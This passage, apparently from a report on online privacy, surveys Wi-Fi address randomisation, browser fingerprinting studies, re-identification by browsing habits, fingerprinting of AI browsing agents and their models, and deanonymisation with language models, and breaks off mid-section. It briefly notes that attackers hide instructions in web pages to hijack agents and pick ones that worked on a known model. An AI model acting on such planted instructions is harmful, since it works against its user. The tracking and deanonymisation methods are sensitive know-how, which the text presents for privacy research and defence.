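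Not every device needs this protection. Henry and Lee distinguish personal devices from shared ones, such as an access point in a crowded airport, whose traffic doesn't reveal what any one person is doing. A fixed address on shared equipment helps the people who maintain it and, like a stable identifier for a company's crawler, exposes little about any one person.

The IEEE added random addresses for network searches to the Wi-Fi standard in 2018. It then developed an amendment, 802.11bh, which lets a network recognise a returning device without giving outsiders a fixed number to follow. The IEEE 802.11 Working Group (2024) describes two methods, Device ID and Identifiable Random MAC. IETF slides from 2023 explain how both methods worked in an early draft.

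With Device ID, the phone sends the network an identifier that is meaningless to anyone else. If the phone has to send it before the connection is secure, the identifier changes after each use, because a stranger could have recorded it. With Identifiable Random MAC, the phone chooses its own random addresses and sends them to the network while setting up a secure connection. The network can then look up an address it already has on record, which avoids the long searches needed to recognise randomised RFID tags. Both methods let the network recognise a returning device, so they protect Ana from eavesdroppers but not from the network's operator.

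The IEEE published 802.11bh on 3 June 2025 (IEEE, 2025). Both of its methods for recognising phones are optional, so a network still needs another way to recognise phones that don't support them. A separate project, 802.11bi, is meant to add stronger privacy protections to Wi-Fi itself. Zúñiga and colleagues report that a task group was working on it in 2024, when 802.11bh was also still in development.

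## Browser fingerprints and browsing habits

A phone that changes its Wi-Fi address may still send the same list of technical capabilities, and web browsers have a similar weakness. Websites usually recognise a returning browser by its cookie. If Ana deletes her cookies, the letting site gives her a new one with a different value on her next visit. But the site can also read technical traits of her browser and computer, which together form a browser fingerprint, and compare them with traits it recorded earlier. The site stores the fingerprint on its own server, not on Ana's computer, so she can't find or delete it.

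### What a site reads from a browser

A browser sends some traits with every request, such as its version, the operating system and the user's preferred languages. A script on the page can read others, such as the screen size and time zone. Browsers provide this information for ordinary reasons. For example, a site needs the screen size to lay out a page, and developers want exact version numbers to diagnose faults.

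Scripts can also detect traits that the browser doesn't list. To check for a font, a script has the browser display text in it and measures the text's dimensions. If the font is missing, the browser substitutes another, which usually changes the dimensions. Gómez-Boix, Laperdrix and Baudry (2018) tested for 66 fonts this way in *Hiding in the Crowd*. They also used canvas fingerprinting, in which a script has the browser draw a picture containing text, emojis and curves, then reads back the pixels. The picture depends on hardware and software, so two computers given the same instructions may draw it slightly differently.

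In *How Unique Is Your Web Browser?* (2010), Eckersley measured for EFF how many bits of identifying information each of eight traits revealed about 470,161 browsers. The time zone revealed 3.04 bits on average, enough to narrow a set of browsers to about one in 8. The list of plugins (add-on programs such as Adobe Flash) revealed 15.4 bits, enough to narrow the set to about one in 43,000.

The eight averages add up to 55.7 bits, but the whole fingerprint measured only 18.1 bits, partly because traits such as the operating system and the fonts overlap. The sample size also limits the result, because even a unique fingerprint among 470,161 browsers measures only log₂(470,161), or 18.8 bits. The true figure could therefore be higher than 18.1 bits.

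A fingerprint can help a tracker even if several browsers share it. Eckersley estimated that 15 to 20 bits of identifying information would almost always be enough to single out a browser among those on the same provider's network. If Ana deletes her cookies but stays on her home connection, a site could probably use her fingerprint and network to link her new cookie to the old one.

### Following a browser when its fingerprint changes

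Fingerprints change when a browser updates itself, or when its user installs a font or connects another screen. Of 8,833 people whose visits to Eckersley's test site spanned more than a day, 37.4 per cent had a fingerprint that changed at least once. That figure probably overstates how often fingerprints normally change, because the site told visitors how unusual their browsers were, which encouraged them to experiment with their settings.

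Eckersley wrote a simple program to match each new fingerprint with its predecessor. It made a match only if it found a single earlier fingerprint that differed in exactly one of the eight traits. It accepted any change of time zone or screen size, but a new list of fonts or plugins had to closely resemble the old one. The program matched 65 per cent of the changed fingerprints correctly and 0.56 per cent wrongly, and made no match for the rest. These figures exclude people who had switched off JavaScript.

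*ThresholdFP* (Şamlıoğlu, Taşçı and colleagues, 2025) allows several traits to change at once. It gives low scores to traits that change often and high scores to traits that rarely do. It then adds up the scores of the traits that differ between two fingerprints, and treats the new fingerprint as a later version of the old one if the total is below a threshold. In two real datasets, it followed browsers for an average of 55.7 and 50.1 days. However, it compares a new fingerprint only with earlier ones from the same user, as a bank might when a customer logs in. An advertising company trying to recognise a stranger would have to search everyone's fingerprints.

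A search that large produces many false matches. In *Rethinking Fingerprinting*, Crichton, Cranor and Christin (2025) calculate that a matching method with an error rate of only 0.61 per cent would produce 78 false matches for every true one among 25,000 users. This is because each browser has one true predecessor and thousands of wrong candidates.

### Why one study found far fewer unique browsers

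Laperdrix, Rudametkin and Baudry concluded in *Beauty and the Beast* (2016) that fingerprinting was still as easy as Eckersley had found it. Two years later, Gómez-Boix and colleagues found a much lower share of unique browsers.

| Study | Fingerprints | Who took part | Share unique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eckersley (2010) | 470,161 | Visitors to Panopticlick, a fingerprinting test site publicised by technology news sites and social media | 83.6 per cent |
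| Laperdrix and colleagues (2016) | 118,934 | Visitors to AmIUnique, another test site | 89.4 per cent |
| Gómez-Boix and colleagues (2018) | 2,067,942 | Readers of a weather page and a political news page on a popular French website | 33.6 per cent |

Sample size explains part of the difference, because a browser is more likely to share its fingerprint with another in a sample of two million than in one of 119,000. Gómez-Boix and colleagues checked this by drawing smaller samples, each the size of the AmIUnique study. In these, 56 per cent of personal computers and 29 per cent of mobile devices had unique fingerprints, still well below the earlier results.

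The test sites also attracted people who cared about privacy and often had unusual computers. Linux ran on 16.9 per cent of the personal computers in the AmIUnique data but only 0.9 per cent of those in the French study. But about 98 per cent of the French readers had the same time zone and nearly as many had French as their first language, so these traits did little to tell them apart. An advertising network with customers in many countries would see more variety.

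Browser makers were also removing support for plugins, including Flash, which had let a site read the complete list of fonts at once. The effect is visible in the average bits for each trait, which Gómez-Boix and colleagues compiled from all three studies.

| Trait | Eckersley | Laperdrix and colleagues | Gómez-Boix and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plugins | 15.4 | 11.1 | 9.5 |
| Fonts | 13.9 | 8.4 | 6.9 |
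| Browser and system version | 10.0 | 9.8 | 7.2 |
| Canvas picture | Not measured | 8.3 | 8.5 |
| Screen | 4.8 | 4.9 | 4.8 |
| Time zone | 3.0 | 3.3 | 0.2 |

Plugins were still the most revealing trait of personal computers in the French data. If all the computers had shared the same plugins, the proportion with a unique fingerprint would have fallen from 35.7 to 16.5 per cent.

People who shared a fingerprint could easily lose that protection. Gómez-Boix and colleagues took fingerprints that more than 50 browsers shared and changed one trait at random (the language settings, time zone, fonts or plugins). On personal computers, more than 85 per cent of the fingerprints became unique. For example, a French reader who added Spanish to the browser's languages might no longer match anyone else. Changing fonts or plugins had less effect on phones, but changing the language or time zone still made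 over 60 per cent of their fingerprints unique.

The low French figure also depends on the number of traits, which was 17. Andriamilanto, Allard and colleagues (2020), in *A Large-scale Empirical Analysis of Browser Fingerprints Properties for Web Authentication*, collected 262 traits during the same six months. Crichton and colleagues report that 81.3 to 95.8 per cent of fingerprints were unique in this study and another that used a long list of traits. But a longer list contains more traits that can change. In an ongoing study at the German university FAU, 95.1 per cent of fingerprints are unique among the participants, but only 26.7 per cent are both unique and stable over time.

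### Who uses fingerprints, and who restricts them

Companies use browser fingerprints to detect fraud and automated visitors as well as to track people, so a fingerprinting script on a website isn't proof of tracking. Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Agent Are You?*, used browser and network traits to tell AI agents apart. Crichton and colleagues cite surveys that found fingerprinting on 0.4 per cent of the 10,000 most popular sites in 2013 and on more than 10 per cent of the top 100,000 in 2021. According to *Detecting Bot Detection* (2026), automated surveys probably undercount fingerprinting. Muthu Selva Annamalai and De Cristofaro (2025), in *Beyond the Crawl*, recorded 30 people's real browsing because automated browsers can't solve CAPTCHAs or get past login pages as people can. They describe fingerprinting as increasingly common in profiling and targeted advertising.

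Liu, Dani and colleagues (2024), in *The First Early Evidence of the Use of Browser Fingerprinting*, tested the purpose of fingerprinting more directly. Their automated browser visited sites about one topic, such as computers, so that advertisers would record an interest in that topic. It then visited sites that auction advertising space inside the visitor's browser, where the researchers could see the bids. Advertisers tend to bid more for people they already know something about. If the bids changed when the browser's fingerprint changed, advertisers had probably been using the fingerprint to recognise the browser.

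The bids changed, and the researchers recorded significantly fewer exchanges of data between companies. In some tests, the number of exchanges still varied with the fingerprint after the browser had used the privacy controls that European or Californian law requires. These results are good evidence that some advertisers use fingerprints, though they don't show how many people are tracked. Some bidders may also have bid less because they treated the false fingerprint as a sign of fraud.

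Trackers can also use a fingerprint to restore a deleted cookie. Liu and colleagues found 378 apparent cases, but their manual checks were inconclusive. Crichton and colleagues cite a separate study that found this practice on 3.8 per cent of the top 30,000 websites.

Mozilla has been adding defences against fingerprinting to Firefox since 2021. According to TechRadar's *Firefox's new anti-fingerprinting protections cut user tracking by 70%*, fingerprinting scripts could single out more than 60 per cent of Firefox users without any protection. Mozilla's *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2025 Q3* (2025) reports that standard values for screen size, processor cores and touch input reduced the share from about 35 to 20 per cent. Mozilla's *Firefox expands fingerprint protections* says the newer defences also work against companies missing from its lists of known trackers. In 2026 Firefox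 151 made canvas results, available screen size and the number of touch points uniform for all users. Mozilla's *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q2* (2026) predicts that these changes will reduce the share of unique users on macOS by more than 20 per cent. All these figures are Mozilla's own measurements or forecasts.

Other browser makers have taken similar steps. Şamlıoğlu and colleagues note that Brave alters the canvas picture that a site reads. Browser makers also removed a feature that reported a device's battery level, after researchers showed that websites could use the level as a short-term identifier. Gómez-Boix and colleagues say that this case changed how new browser features gain approval and that the web standards body W3C has drafted guidance on preventing fingerprinting.

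Privacy law can cover fingerprints as well as cookies. Gómez-Boix and colleagues collected fingerprints only from visitors who had accepted cookies, to comply with European directives and the French data protection authority. Liu and colleagues argue that fingerprints should also fall under the European requirement for consent and the Californian right to opt out of the sale of personal data. *Adtech and Real-Time Bidding under European Data Protection Law* (2025) classes fingerprinting as "inferred tracking", in which a company works out who a visitor probably is from the traces they leave. These rules are hard to enforce because fingerprinting leaves nothing on the user's computer for an investigator to find.

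### Recognising people by the sites they visit

Crichton and colleagues studied whether a tracker could recognise people by their browsing habits after losing track of their cookies or browser fingerprints. Their data came from an Internet Explorer security toolbar that a company in Japan offered to its customers, who had agreed to the collection of their data for research. From January 2019 to February 2021, the toolbar recorded the pages that 1.13 million people visited, with about 150,000 active on an average day. The researchers kept only the website's name from each page address and replaced it with a number.

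The researchers counted each person's daily visits to each of the 10,000 most popular sites, and gave less weight to sites that nearly everyone uses. They trained a neural network on browsing from before a certain date, then gave it one day of a person's browsing from after that date. The network ranked the known users by how likely each was to be that person. The researchers measured anonymity by how many candidates remained.

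People lost most of their anonymity quickly. The percentages below cover the Japanese data and two smaller datasets from German and Italian universities. The last column applies them to a crowd of 25,000 people.

| Page requests observed | Typical time since browsing began | Average anonymity lost | Candidates left out of 25,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 to 60 seconds | 78 to 85 per cent | 3,750 to 5,500 |
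| 30 | 3.5 to 10 minutes | More than 90 per cent | Fewer than 2,500 |
| 100 to 250 | 15 minutes to 2 hours 40 minutes | More than 95 per cent | Fewer than 1,250 |

The reduction of 78 to 85 per cent in the first minute is a loss of only 2 to 3 bits, which might be enough to choose an advertisement but not to identify Ana.

Sessions also varied widely around these averages. With a full day's browsing and 150,000 users, an average of about 8,000 candidates remained per session, but more than half of the sessions had fewer than ten. People were easier to recognise if they often returned to unusual sites. Browsing popular sites, or a wide variety of them, offered more protection. Most people had at least one session that remained completely anonymous.

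Habits changed slowly. The researchers measured the program's accuracy with an F1 score, which combines the share of its matches that are correct with the share of true matches it finds. A perfect score is 1. Among 25,000 regular users, the score fell from 0.571 to 0.339 when the known browsing was 540 days older. A smaller study, *Browsing behavior exposes identities on the Web* (2023), also found lasting habits, re-identifying 80 per cent of 2,148 German users across different periods.

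The toolbar recorded every site that people visited in that browser. The letting site can record only Ana's visits to its own pages, so it couldn't use this method to recognise her. An internet provider or an advertising network with scripts on many sites could, if it had already linked some earlier browsing to her. The program worked best with 15 to 25 earlier days of browsing, although one day was enough to remove 84 to 95 per cent of a person's anonymity on average.

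The test was easier than real tracking in some respects. Everyone in it had earlier and later browsing on record, so the program never had to detect new users. The researchers also left out sessions with fewer than five requests. The Japanese data probably came mostly from work computers, and none of it came from phones.

Browsing habits could also reduce the false matches that make browser fingerprints unreliable among many users. Crichton and colleagues calculated how well a tracker would do if it first used habits to find the most likely candidates and then compared only their browser fingerprints. With 25,000 users, browser fingerprints alone gave an F1 score of 0.025, while the combination reached 0.58 after 30 requests and eventually about 0.81. With several days of browsing after the change of identifier, the combination reached 0.869 among 100,000 users.

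Nobody has tested this combination on real people. The toolbar didn't record browser fingerprints, so Crichton and colleagues used the error rate from the study by Andriamilanto and colleagues. They also assumed that people's browsing habits are independent of their browser traits. If users of one browser tend to visit the same sites, the combination would work less well.

### Making browsers look alike, or adding noise

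Tor Browser sends its traffic through the Tor network and tries to make all its users look the same. A website can usually tell that a visitor uses Tor Browser but should learn little about which user it is. Eckersley found that TorButton, the add-on that made users look alike at the time, was one of the few effective defences. Blocking JavaScript was another, and in the French data it would have reduced the share of personal computers with unique fingerprints from 35.7 to 0.7 per cent. But many websites don't work without JavaScript.

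Making browsers look identical fails as a defense if even one trait still differs. A user who installs an extra add-on or changes the language settings may stand out. The defense also needs enough users on each site. If Ana is the only person who visits her clinic's website with Tor Browser this month, the clinic can link her visits, however many people use the browser elsewhere.

A browser can instead add random noise, so that a site reads slightly different values at different times. According to TechRadar, Firefox has added noise to canvas images, which a site draws and reads back, and has used standard values for other traits. Noise can keep a browser's canvas image from matching an earlier one without requiring every computer to draw the same image.

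However, noise that stays the same on every site becomes an identifier itself. If the noise changes at every reading, a script can detect it by drawing the same picture twice and comparing the results, and may be able to average it out over many readings. A tracker can also ignore the canvas picture and rely on the screen, fonts and language. A program like the one Şamlıoğlu and colleagues designed would do this automatically, because it gives little weight to traits that change often.

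A rare defence can make its user easier to recognise, as Google's shortened capability list did for its phones. If one person in 10,000 uses a certain privacy tool and a site can detect it, the site gains 13.3 bits of identifying information. In Eckersley's data, all seven users of Browzar, a browser marketed as private, had unique fingerprints. Careless disguises also stood out. Eckersley found 378 browsers that identified themselves as iPhones but had Flash, which iPhones didn't support. A tool with few users can still protect them if they all look the same to a site, but each user is hidden only among the others.

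Neither defence changes which sites a person visits. Crichton and colleagues suggest that browsers could occasionally visit random, little-known sites to disguise their users' habits, but haven't tested the idea. They also recommend replacing identifiers more often, and at the same time for many users. If only Ana's identifier changed on Tuesday, a tracker could easily connect the one new record to the one that had just stopped, but if a million people's identifiers changed at midnight, it would have to choose among a million old records for each new one.

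## What an agent's behaviour reveals when its identifier changes

Suppose Ana's agent deletes its cookies and replaces its identifier, k4t9, at midnight, at the same moment as a million other agents replace theirs. On its next visit, a website could still use its behaviour to try to work out whether the visitor is an agent, which product or language model it is, and whose agent it is. Researchers have shown that websites can do the first and, under controlled conditions, the second. Neither is enough to identify the visitor as Ana's agent. Most of the evidence on whether behaviour can reveal whose agent it is comes from separate research into what people's errands and writing reveal about them.

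### Telling an agent from a person

Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026), in *FP-Agent*, built a website that recorded typing, scrolling and mouse movements, and sent seven agents to it. Five were commercial: Atlas and ChatGPT Agent from OpenAI, Claude for Chrome from Anthropic, Comet from Perplexity and Manus from Meta. The other two, Browser Use and Skyvern, were open source. Each agent made 1,000 visits, divided among booking a flight, shopping and posting in a forum. For comparison, 56 students did the same tasks three times each on their own computers.

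The agents were easy to tell from the students. When a person moves a mouse, the browser reports a stream of positions along a curve, but the agents jumped straight to each target and clicked. Several agents pasted text or filled in a field without pressing any keys. Manus did press keys, but on average it left only 1.4 milliseconds between releasing one and pressing the next. ChatGPT Agent pasted with the Windows shortcut, Ctrl+V, even when its browser reported running on a Mac.

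Websites don't necessarily use these clues yet. When Wang and colleagues switched on Cloudflare's free controls against AI bots, only one of the seven agents, Manus, failed to complete the tasks, probably because it identifies itself to Cloudflare. The researchers had also trained a classifier (a program that learns from labelled examples) on visits by these agents, and it recognised all seven.

The students are a narrow sample of internet users. Someone who navigates by keyboard or dictates text may also produce few mouse movements, and the researchers didn't measure how often their classifier would mistake such a person for an agent. The agents also didn't try to pass as human. A developer could add curved mouse movements and slower typing, and Claude for Chrome already switched from filling in fields to pressing keys when the researchers told it to.

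### Telling one product from another

Wang and colleagues also tested whether a website could tell the seven agents apart. Classifying them by browser traits, such as screen size and fonts, gave an average F1 score of about 0.8, and classifying them by behaviour gave more than 0.99. Browser traits did worse mainly because Atlas, Claude and Browser Use had identical fingerprints when they ran on the same Mac, so the trait-based classifier labelled all three as Atlas.

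The differences in behaviour came largely from how each developer had written the software. Skyvern, for example, enters most of a long text at once and types only the last 20 characters. Browser Use clears each field before filling it, so on a long form it produces about twice as many recorded changes as other agents. The classifier needed about three minutes of behaviour to reach its best score, or one minute if it could also use browser traits.

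It also needed training data from the agents doing similar tasks. When the researchers trained it on two of the tasks and tested it on the third, the score from behaviour alone fell to between 0.63 and 0.80. Adding browser traits raised the score to between 0.93 and 0.97, because an agent's browser stays the same whatever the task.

Kang and colleagues reported that their classifier identified six agents from behaviour alone with 100 per cent accuracy, based on 30 runs of each. It was less accurate when it used traits of the network connection, since Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT connected in nearly the same way. It never correctly identified Gemini from those traits.

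The perfect score comes from a small and very uniform test. Every agent received the same instructions for the same seven pages, and the classifier had data from 29 other runs by each agent when it classified the thirtieth. Some of the traits it used may not exist outside this test. For example, it used the list of pages visited, and four of the agents skipped the last page in all 30 runs. The people in the comparison all used the researchers' laptop, so their network traits describe one computer rather than 30.

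A website could use this kind of recognition to block or slow down a product that causes trouble but doesn't sign its requests. However, this would affect every customer of that product, just as acting on a signature from assistant.example would.

### Telling one model from another

The same language model can power many products, and some products let the user choose between models. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) tested whether a website could recognise which model an agent was using. They were mainly concerned about attackers, who can hide instructions in a web page to hijack an agent. An attacker who knows the model can choose instructions that have worked on it before.

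The researchers ran 14 models in the same harness, the software that turns a model's output into clicks and typing. Each model answered 600 questions using Wikipedia and did 450 shopping tasks on Amazon. The researchers then used a classifier to identify the models from only what a script on the page could record, such as the timing of actions and the positions of clicks. Its F1 score was 0.96 for Seed-2.0-Lite on one set of questions and 0.97 for Qwen3.5-27B on another. These are among the best results for single models, and the average across all 14 was between 0.73 and 0.79, depending on the set of tasks.

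The score fell sharply when the conditions changed.

| What the classifier learned from | What it had to recognise | Average F1 score | Score from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same kind of task on the same site | 14 models | 0.73 to 0.79 | 0.07 |
| A different set of tasks on the same site | 14 models | 0.41 to 0.56 | 0.07 |
| The other website | 14 models | 0.26 to 0.30 | 0.07 |
| A different harness | 6 models | 0.10 to 0.21 | 0.17 |
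| Both harnesses together | 6 models | 0.74 to 0.81 | 0.17 |

The fourth row shows that a website cannot learn a model's "style" once and recognise it in every harness. The harness determines which actions are possible, and the classifier learns how a model behaves within those limits. A website can address this by collecting examples from each harness it expects to encounter, as the last row shows.

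The most useful clues were about timing, such as how long an agent waited before its first action and how much its pauses varied. Lugoloobi and colleagues therefore added random delays between actions. The delays made a classifier trained on undelayed visits less accurate, but it regained most of its accuracy after retraining on delayed ones. The retrained classifier relied more on where the agents clicked and how often they pressed keys such as Enter.

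Giving every model the same detailed browsing procedure had a similar effect. In a test with four models, the score dropped from 0.92 to 0.44, then rose to 0.96 once the classifier was trained on visits that followed the procedure. Both defences can still delay a tracker that has no matching examples, particularly if the agent's developer keeps changing them. Short visits also reveal less. The average score was 0.27 after ten recorded events and 0.56 after 50, and it levelled off at about 0.75.

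### New agents and new versions

In most of these tests, the classifier had to choose from a fixed list that always included the right answer (a closed set). On the open web, a classifier that couldn't answer "none of these" would label a new product as whichever known one it most resembled. A longer list also makes the choice harder. In Lugoloobi and colleagues' tests, the average score was about 0.97 with two models to choose from and 0.74 to 0.78 with 14.

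Another test checked whether a classifier could detect an unfamiliar model. The classifier was trained on 13 models and scored on how often it rated a visit by a fourteenth as stranger than a visit by one of the 13. Random guessing would score 0.5. The score was above 0.6 for most of the left-out models, and reached 0.84 for GPT-5.4 on one set of tasks. Seed-2.0-Lite was on average the easiest model to recognise when the classifier had been trained on it, but when it was left out, the score was below 0.5 on three of the four sets.

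Software updates cause a related problem, because many of the behaviours that identify a product are settings a developer can change in minutes. Kang and colleagues didn't test their classifier on later versions of the agents, but they expect it to become less accurate. Wang and colleagues saw little change in most commercial agents during data collection, but ChatGPT Agent's browser fingerprint changed several times.

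A website can keep up with agent updates by collecting new examples and retraining its classifier. Lugoloobi and colleagues recorded all their visits in about three days, spent $2,890 on the paid models, and retrained the classifier in a few seconds. An update could even help a tracker for a while if customers install it at different times, because fewer people would be running the old version each day, making each of them easier to single out.

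### Recognising a product is not recognising its user

None of these experiments tested whether one person's agent can be distinguished from another's. Kang and colleagues' paper is titled "Whose Agent Are You?", but their classifier could only output product names. Even if a website recognised Ana's product without error, it could not tell which of the product's 80 million customers she was. Knowing the model and version would narrow the group, but millions of people might still share both.

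Two copies of the same product might still behave differently because their users have given them different instructions or because they remember different things. In the test with the detailed browsing procedure, changing the models' instructions altered their behaviour enough to confuse a classifier, so a user's standing instructions, such as always sorting by price or reading reviews first, might also leave a recognisable pattern. However, the researchers changed the instructions for all the models at once, so their result doesn't show whether one user's copy could be told apart from another's.

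For now, the clearest technical link to a user is the computer the agent runs on. Atlas, Claude for Chrome, Comet and Browser Use run in a browser on the user's machine. In Wang and colleagues' tests, they generally reported that machine's real traits, and each agent produced about as many fingerprints as the number of computers it ran on. By comparison, the students' own computers produced 57 fingerprints. If Ana's agent runs on her laptop, a website may be able to recognise the laptop after k4t9 has gone, using the same methods as when she browses herself. The agent's requests also come from her home internet address.

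Manus and ChatGPT Agent run on their providers' servers. A thousand visits by Manus produced only five browser fingerprints, one of which accounted for 97 per cent of the visits. ChatGPT Agent produced seven. If customers' agents all run on such similar machines, their users are hard to tell apart by fingerprint, as Tor Browser's users are meant to be. However, the researchers made all these visits themselves and didn't compare different customers' agents. A provider that gave each customer a permanent virtual computer, with its own saved logins and settings, might make its customers easier to tell apart.

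Skyvern is a partial exception. It ran on the researchers' computers but replaced some of the computers' traits with fixed values, such as a New York time zone and a standard screen size. Other local agents could do the same, which would protect their users if enough copies reported the same values.

### What an agent's errands reveal to a network observer

An agent can also expose its user through the websites it visits. In *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents*, Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2025) studied agents that run on the user's computer and research questions on the web. Such an agent typically contacts 70 to 140 domains in a short time to answer one question. An internet provider can usually see these domain names even when the connections are encrypted, but a single website sees too little of the traffic to learn about the user this way.

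The researchers gave a language model five examples, each with a question and the list of domains an agent had visited to answer it. They then showed it a new list and asked it to reconstruct the question. A second model scored how closely the reconstruction matched the original, from 0 to 1. Across 20 questions, the average score was 0.77 for the goal and 0.74 for the kind of source needed, but only 0.52 for the meaning of the specific subject. The provider might therefore infer that Ana was looking for a specialist more reliably than it could infer which illness she had.

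These averages are ratings of similarity, so 0.77 doesn't mean the model recovered 77 per cent of the questions. Unrelated questions can also resemble each other somewhat. When the model saw only 2 per cent of the domains, the score for having the same goal was still 0.35.

In a second experiment, Jeong and colleagues tried to infer the personal traits of invented people. Each person had 32 traits, such as age, religion and employment. A language model wrote several questions a day for each person over a simulated week, and an agent researched the answers. After three sessions, the attack typically inferred 6 to 10 traits with a similarity score above 0.7. After seven, it typically inferred 12 to 14, and the highest total was 19.

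Some of these inferences are less impressive than they sound, because the questions deliberately reflected five of each person's traits, and real people may reveal theirs less often. Some traits, such as not being a veteran, are safe guesses for most people. More importantly for rotation, the observer already knew which seven sessions belonged together, for instance because they came from the same internet address. The experiment therefore shows how much a linked week of errands can reveal, but it doesn't show whether an observer could link the days without help.

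Visiting fewer sites would reveal less. A language model graded reports based on a tenth of the domains about as good as full ones, while the score for recovering the goal dropped from 0.77 to 0.61. Having the agent research a single decoy question at the same time produced the same drop. Decoys reduced the typical accuracy for occupational traits from 0.90 to 0.68 but had no effect on traits such as lifestyle. Jeong and colleagues consider a VPN or an anonymity network the only robust protection.

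If the agent runs on its provider's servers, Ana's internet provider can't see which sites the agent visits, but it can still see her encrypted exchanges with the agent. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes AgentPrint, a system that analyses the size and timing of these exchanges. An agent that generates an image, for example, sends some text, pauses and then sends a large burst of data. AgentPrint achieved an average F1 score of 0.87 in identifying which of 50 specialised agents someone was using.

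The researchers then used the mix of agents a person relied on to guess which of 12 occupational groups they worked in. The right group was among the system's top three guesses for 73.9 per cent of simulated users in jobs where such agents are especially useful, and for 58.9 per cent when the test covered all occupations. For 49 real people, the figure was 69.1 per cent. If the 12 groups are equally likely and the right one is among the three guesses, narrowing them to three provides 2 bits of identifying information. An observer might learn that Ana probably works in health care, but would need much more information to identify her.

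### Matching records with language models

To link Ana's old and new identifiers, a service would have to compare many untidy records, which language models have made much easier. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) used these models to find accounts that belonged to the same person. A model first summarises what each account reveals about its owner, such as their job, interests and home town. A search program uses these summaries to find the most similar accounts, and a stronger model then compares the best candidates and estimates how likely each match is.

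One of their tests resembles a change of identifier. They split each of 5,000 Reddit users' comments into an earlier and a later account, with a year's gap between the two, and then tried to find each user's later account among 10,000 candidates. Their system linked about a third of the users at a threshold where 99 per cent of its matches were correct. An older method, based on which forums people had joined, found almost none, even when the researchers allowed one match in ten to be wrong.

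Two accounts were much easier to link when they had more in common. In another test, the researchers linked people's comments in one film forum with their comments in others, using only their opinions of films. Allowing one match in ten to be wrong, they linked 3 per cent of people who had mentioned just one film in both places and 48 per cent of those who had mentioned ten or more.

People reveal much more in hundreds of Reddit comments than an agent does when it asks a shop for a price. An agent also phrases requests in its own words, which may disguise its user's writing style. But Lermen and colleagues relied more on what people said than on their style, so rephrasing would not remove the details most useful for identifying someone. An agent that explains its user's circumstances to get a better answer would reveal more of those details.

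A short record can be enough to identify someone if its details are unusual. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) repeated a well-known attack on anonymous Netflix film ratings. They gave GPT-5 two of a person's ratings and asked it to find that person among 1,000 users. To make this harder, they shifted the dates by up to three weeks and changed about half the scores by one star. GPT-5 found the right person 79.2 per cent of the time and Claude 4.5 did so 53.3 per cent of the time, compared with 56.0 to 60.2 per cent for the method designed for the original attack. With eight ratings, both models exceeded 97 per cent.

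Ko and colleagues also gave a web-searching agent 40 search histories that the internet company AOL had released without names in 2006. The agent identified ten of the people, and the researchers confirmed each match from public sources. This rate is not typical, because they had chosen long histories that kept mentioning the same places, jobs or interests. In a separate test with constructed records, Claude 4.5 linked records to the right person in 16 of 20 cases, even though the researchers had asked only for an ordinary analysis. A company might therefore link customers' records without intending to.

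### An agent with a new identifier every day

Suppose Ana's agent checks the price of her weekly shop at an online supermarket every morning and uses a new identifier each day. It runs on its provider's servers, so its browser looks like everyone else's. Until it places an order, it gives the supermarket only her delivery area. One morning, 100,000 other agents also visit the site. The figures below are invented, and each share applies only to the agents that fit all the earlier rows.

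| Detail that stays the same | Share of the remaining agents that fit | Other agents left |
|---|---|---|
| None | All | 100,000 |
| Delivery area | 1 in 500 | 200 |
| Weekly limit of $70 | 1 in 5 | 40 |
| Visits between seven and eight, after Ana's night shift | 1 in 10 | 4 |
| Always asks for the same lactose-free milk | 1 in 20 | 0.2 |

The four details provide 18.9 bits of information, more than the 16.6 needed to single out one agent among 100,000. On average, 0.2 other agents would match all four, so for about four in five customers in Ana's position, no other agent would match. The supermarket could therefore link yesterday's identifier to today's with reasonable confidence, although neither contains anything about her.

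This confidence depends on Ana's agent coming back every day. If it came only one day in seven, for every 100 customers like her the supermarket could expect about 14 to return on a given morning, along with 20 doubles, so only about four in ten matches would be correct. Checking again the next day wouldn't help much, because a double who lives nearby and shops the same way will probably keep doing so. The supermarket would need a new detail to tell them apart.

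Ana's agent could make itself harder to recognise by visiting at random times. That would remove the third detail and raise the average number of doubles from 0.2 to 2, so Ana would be one of about three candidates. It could also round her spending limit or leave the milk off the list until it orders. But the supermarket needs her delivery area if prices or delivery times depend on it. When the agent places an order, her address and payment card will link it to her earlier orders, whatever identifier it uses.

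Linking records from different services is harder, because a detail helps only if both services have it. Ana's job board records her occupation, her clinic records her illness, and her letting site records her rent and moving date. Together these facts nearly identify her, but the services can't use them to match her records because each service holds different ones. If the job board and the letting site had only her city in common, and one person in 1,000 lived there, 80,000 of her product's customers might fit. This is why k4t9 was so useful to the services, and why a cloud agent that changes its identifier might be much harder to track across services than at a single shop.

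### The experiment that is missing

None of these studies tests whether several services can recognise the same user's agent after its identifier changes. Wang et al., Kang et al. and Lugoloobi et al. studied agents but didn't compare users. Lermen et al. and Ko et al. matched people's records, but people had produced those records without agents. Crichton et al. came closer to the right design by following people's browsing habits over time, but those people were also browsing without agents.

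A direct test would need perhaps a few thousand volunteers who used the same version of the same agent for their own errands over several weeks. Each agent would change its identifier, cookies and network address at set times. The researchers would then try to match the old and new records, first at one service and then across several. Some volunteers would need to stop and others start partway through, because a tracker on the open web can't assume every old customer returns. The researchers would also need to report false matches.

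To find out what made people recognisable, the researchers could have some volunteers run the agent on their own computers and others in the cloud, and give part of each group identical errands. If only the agents on people's own computers were recognisable, developers could solve much of the problem by standardising what those agents report about the machine. If cloud agents with identical errands were also recognisable, the cause would probably be their users' standing instructions or the agents' memories. If the matches depended on people's own errands, changing identifiers would protect users only as far as their agents also limited what they told each service.

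## Credentials that can be checked but not linked

If Ana's agent stopped showing k4t9, the job board would still want to check whether it had banned this customer before, and a shop would still want to check whether the agent may spend Ana's money. Cryptographers have designed credentials that allow such checks without giving two services a value they can match.

### A different pseudonym for each service

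Ana's agent can keep one long random secret and calculate a pairwise pseudonym for each service:

pseudonym = H(secret, service's domain name)

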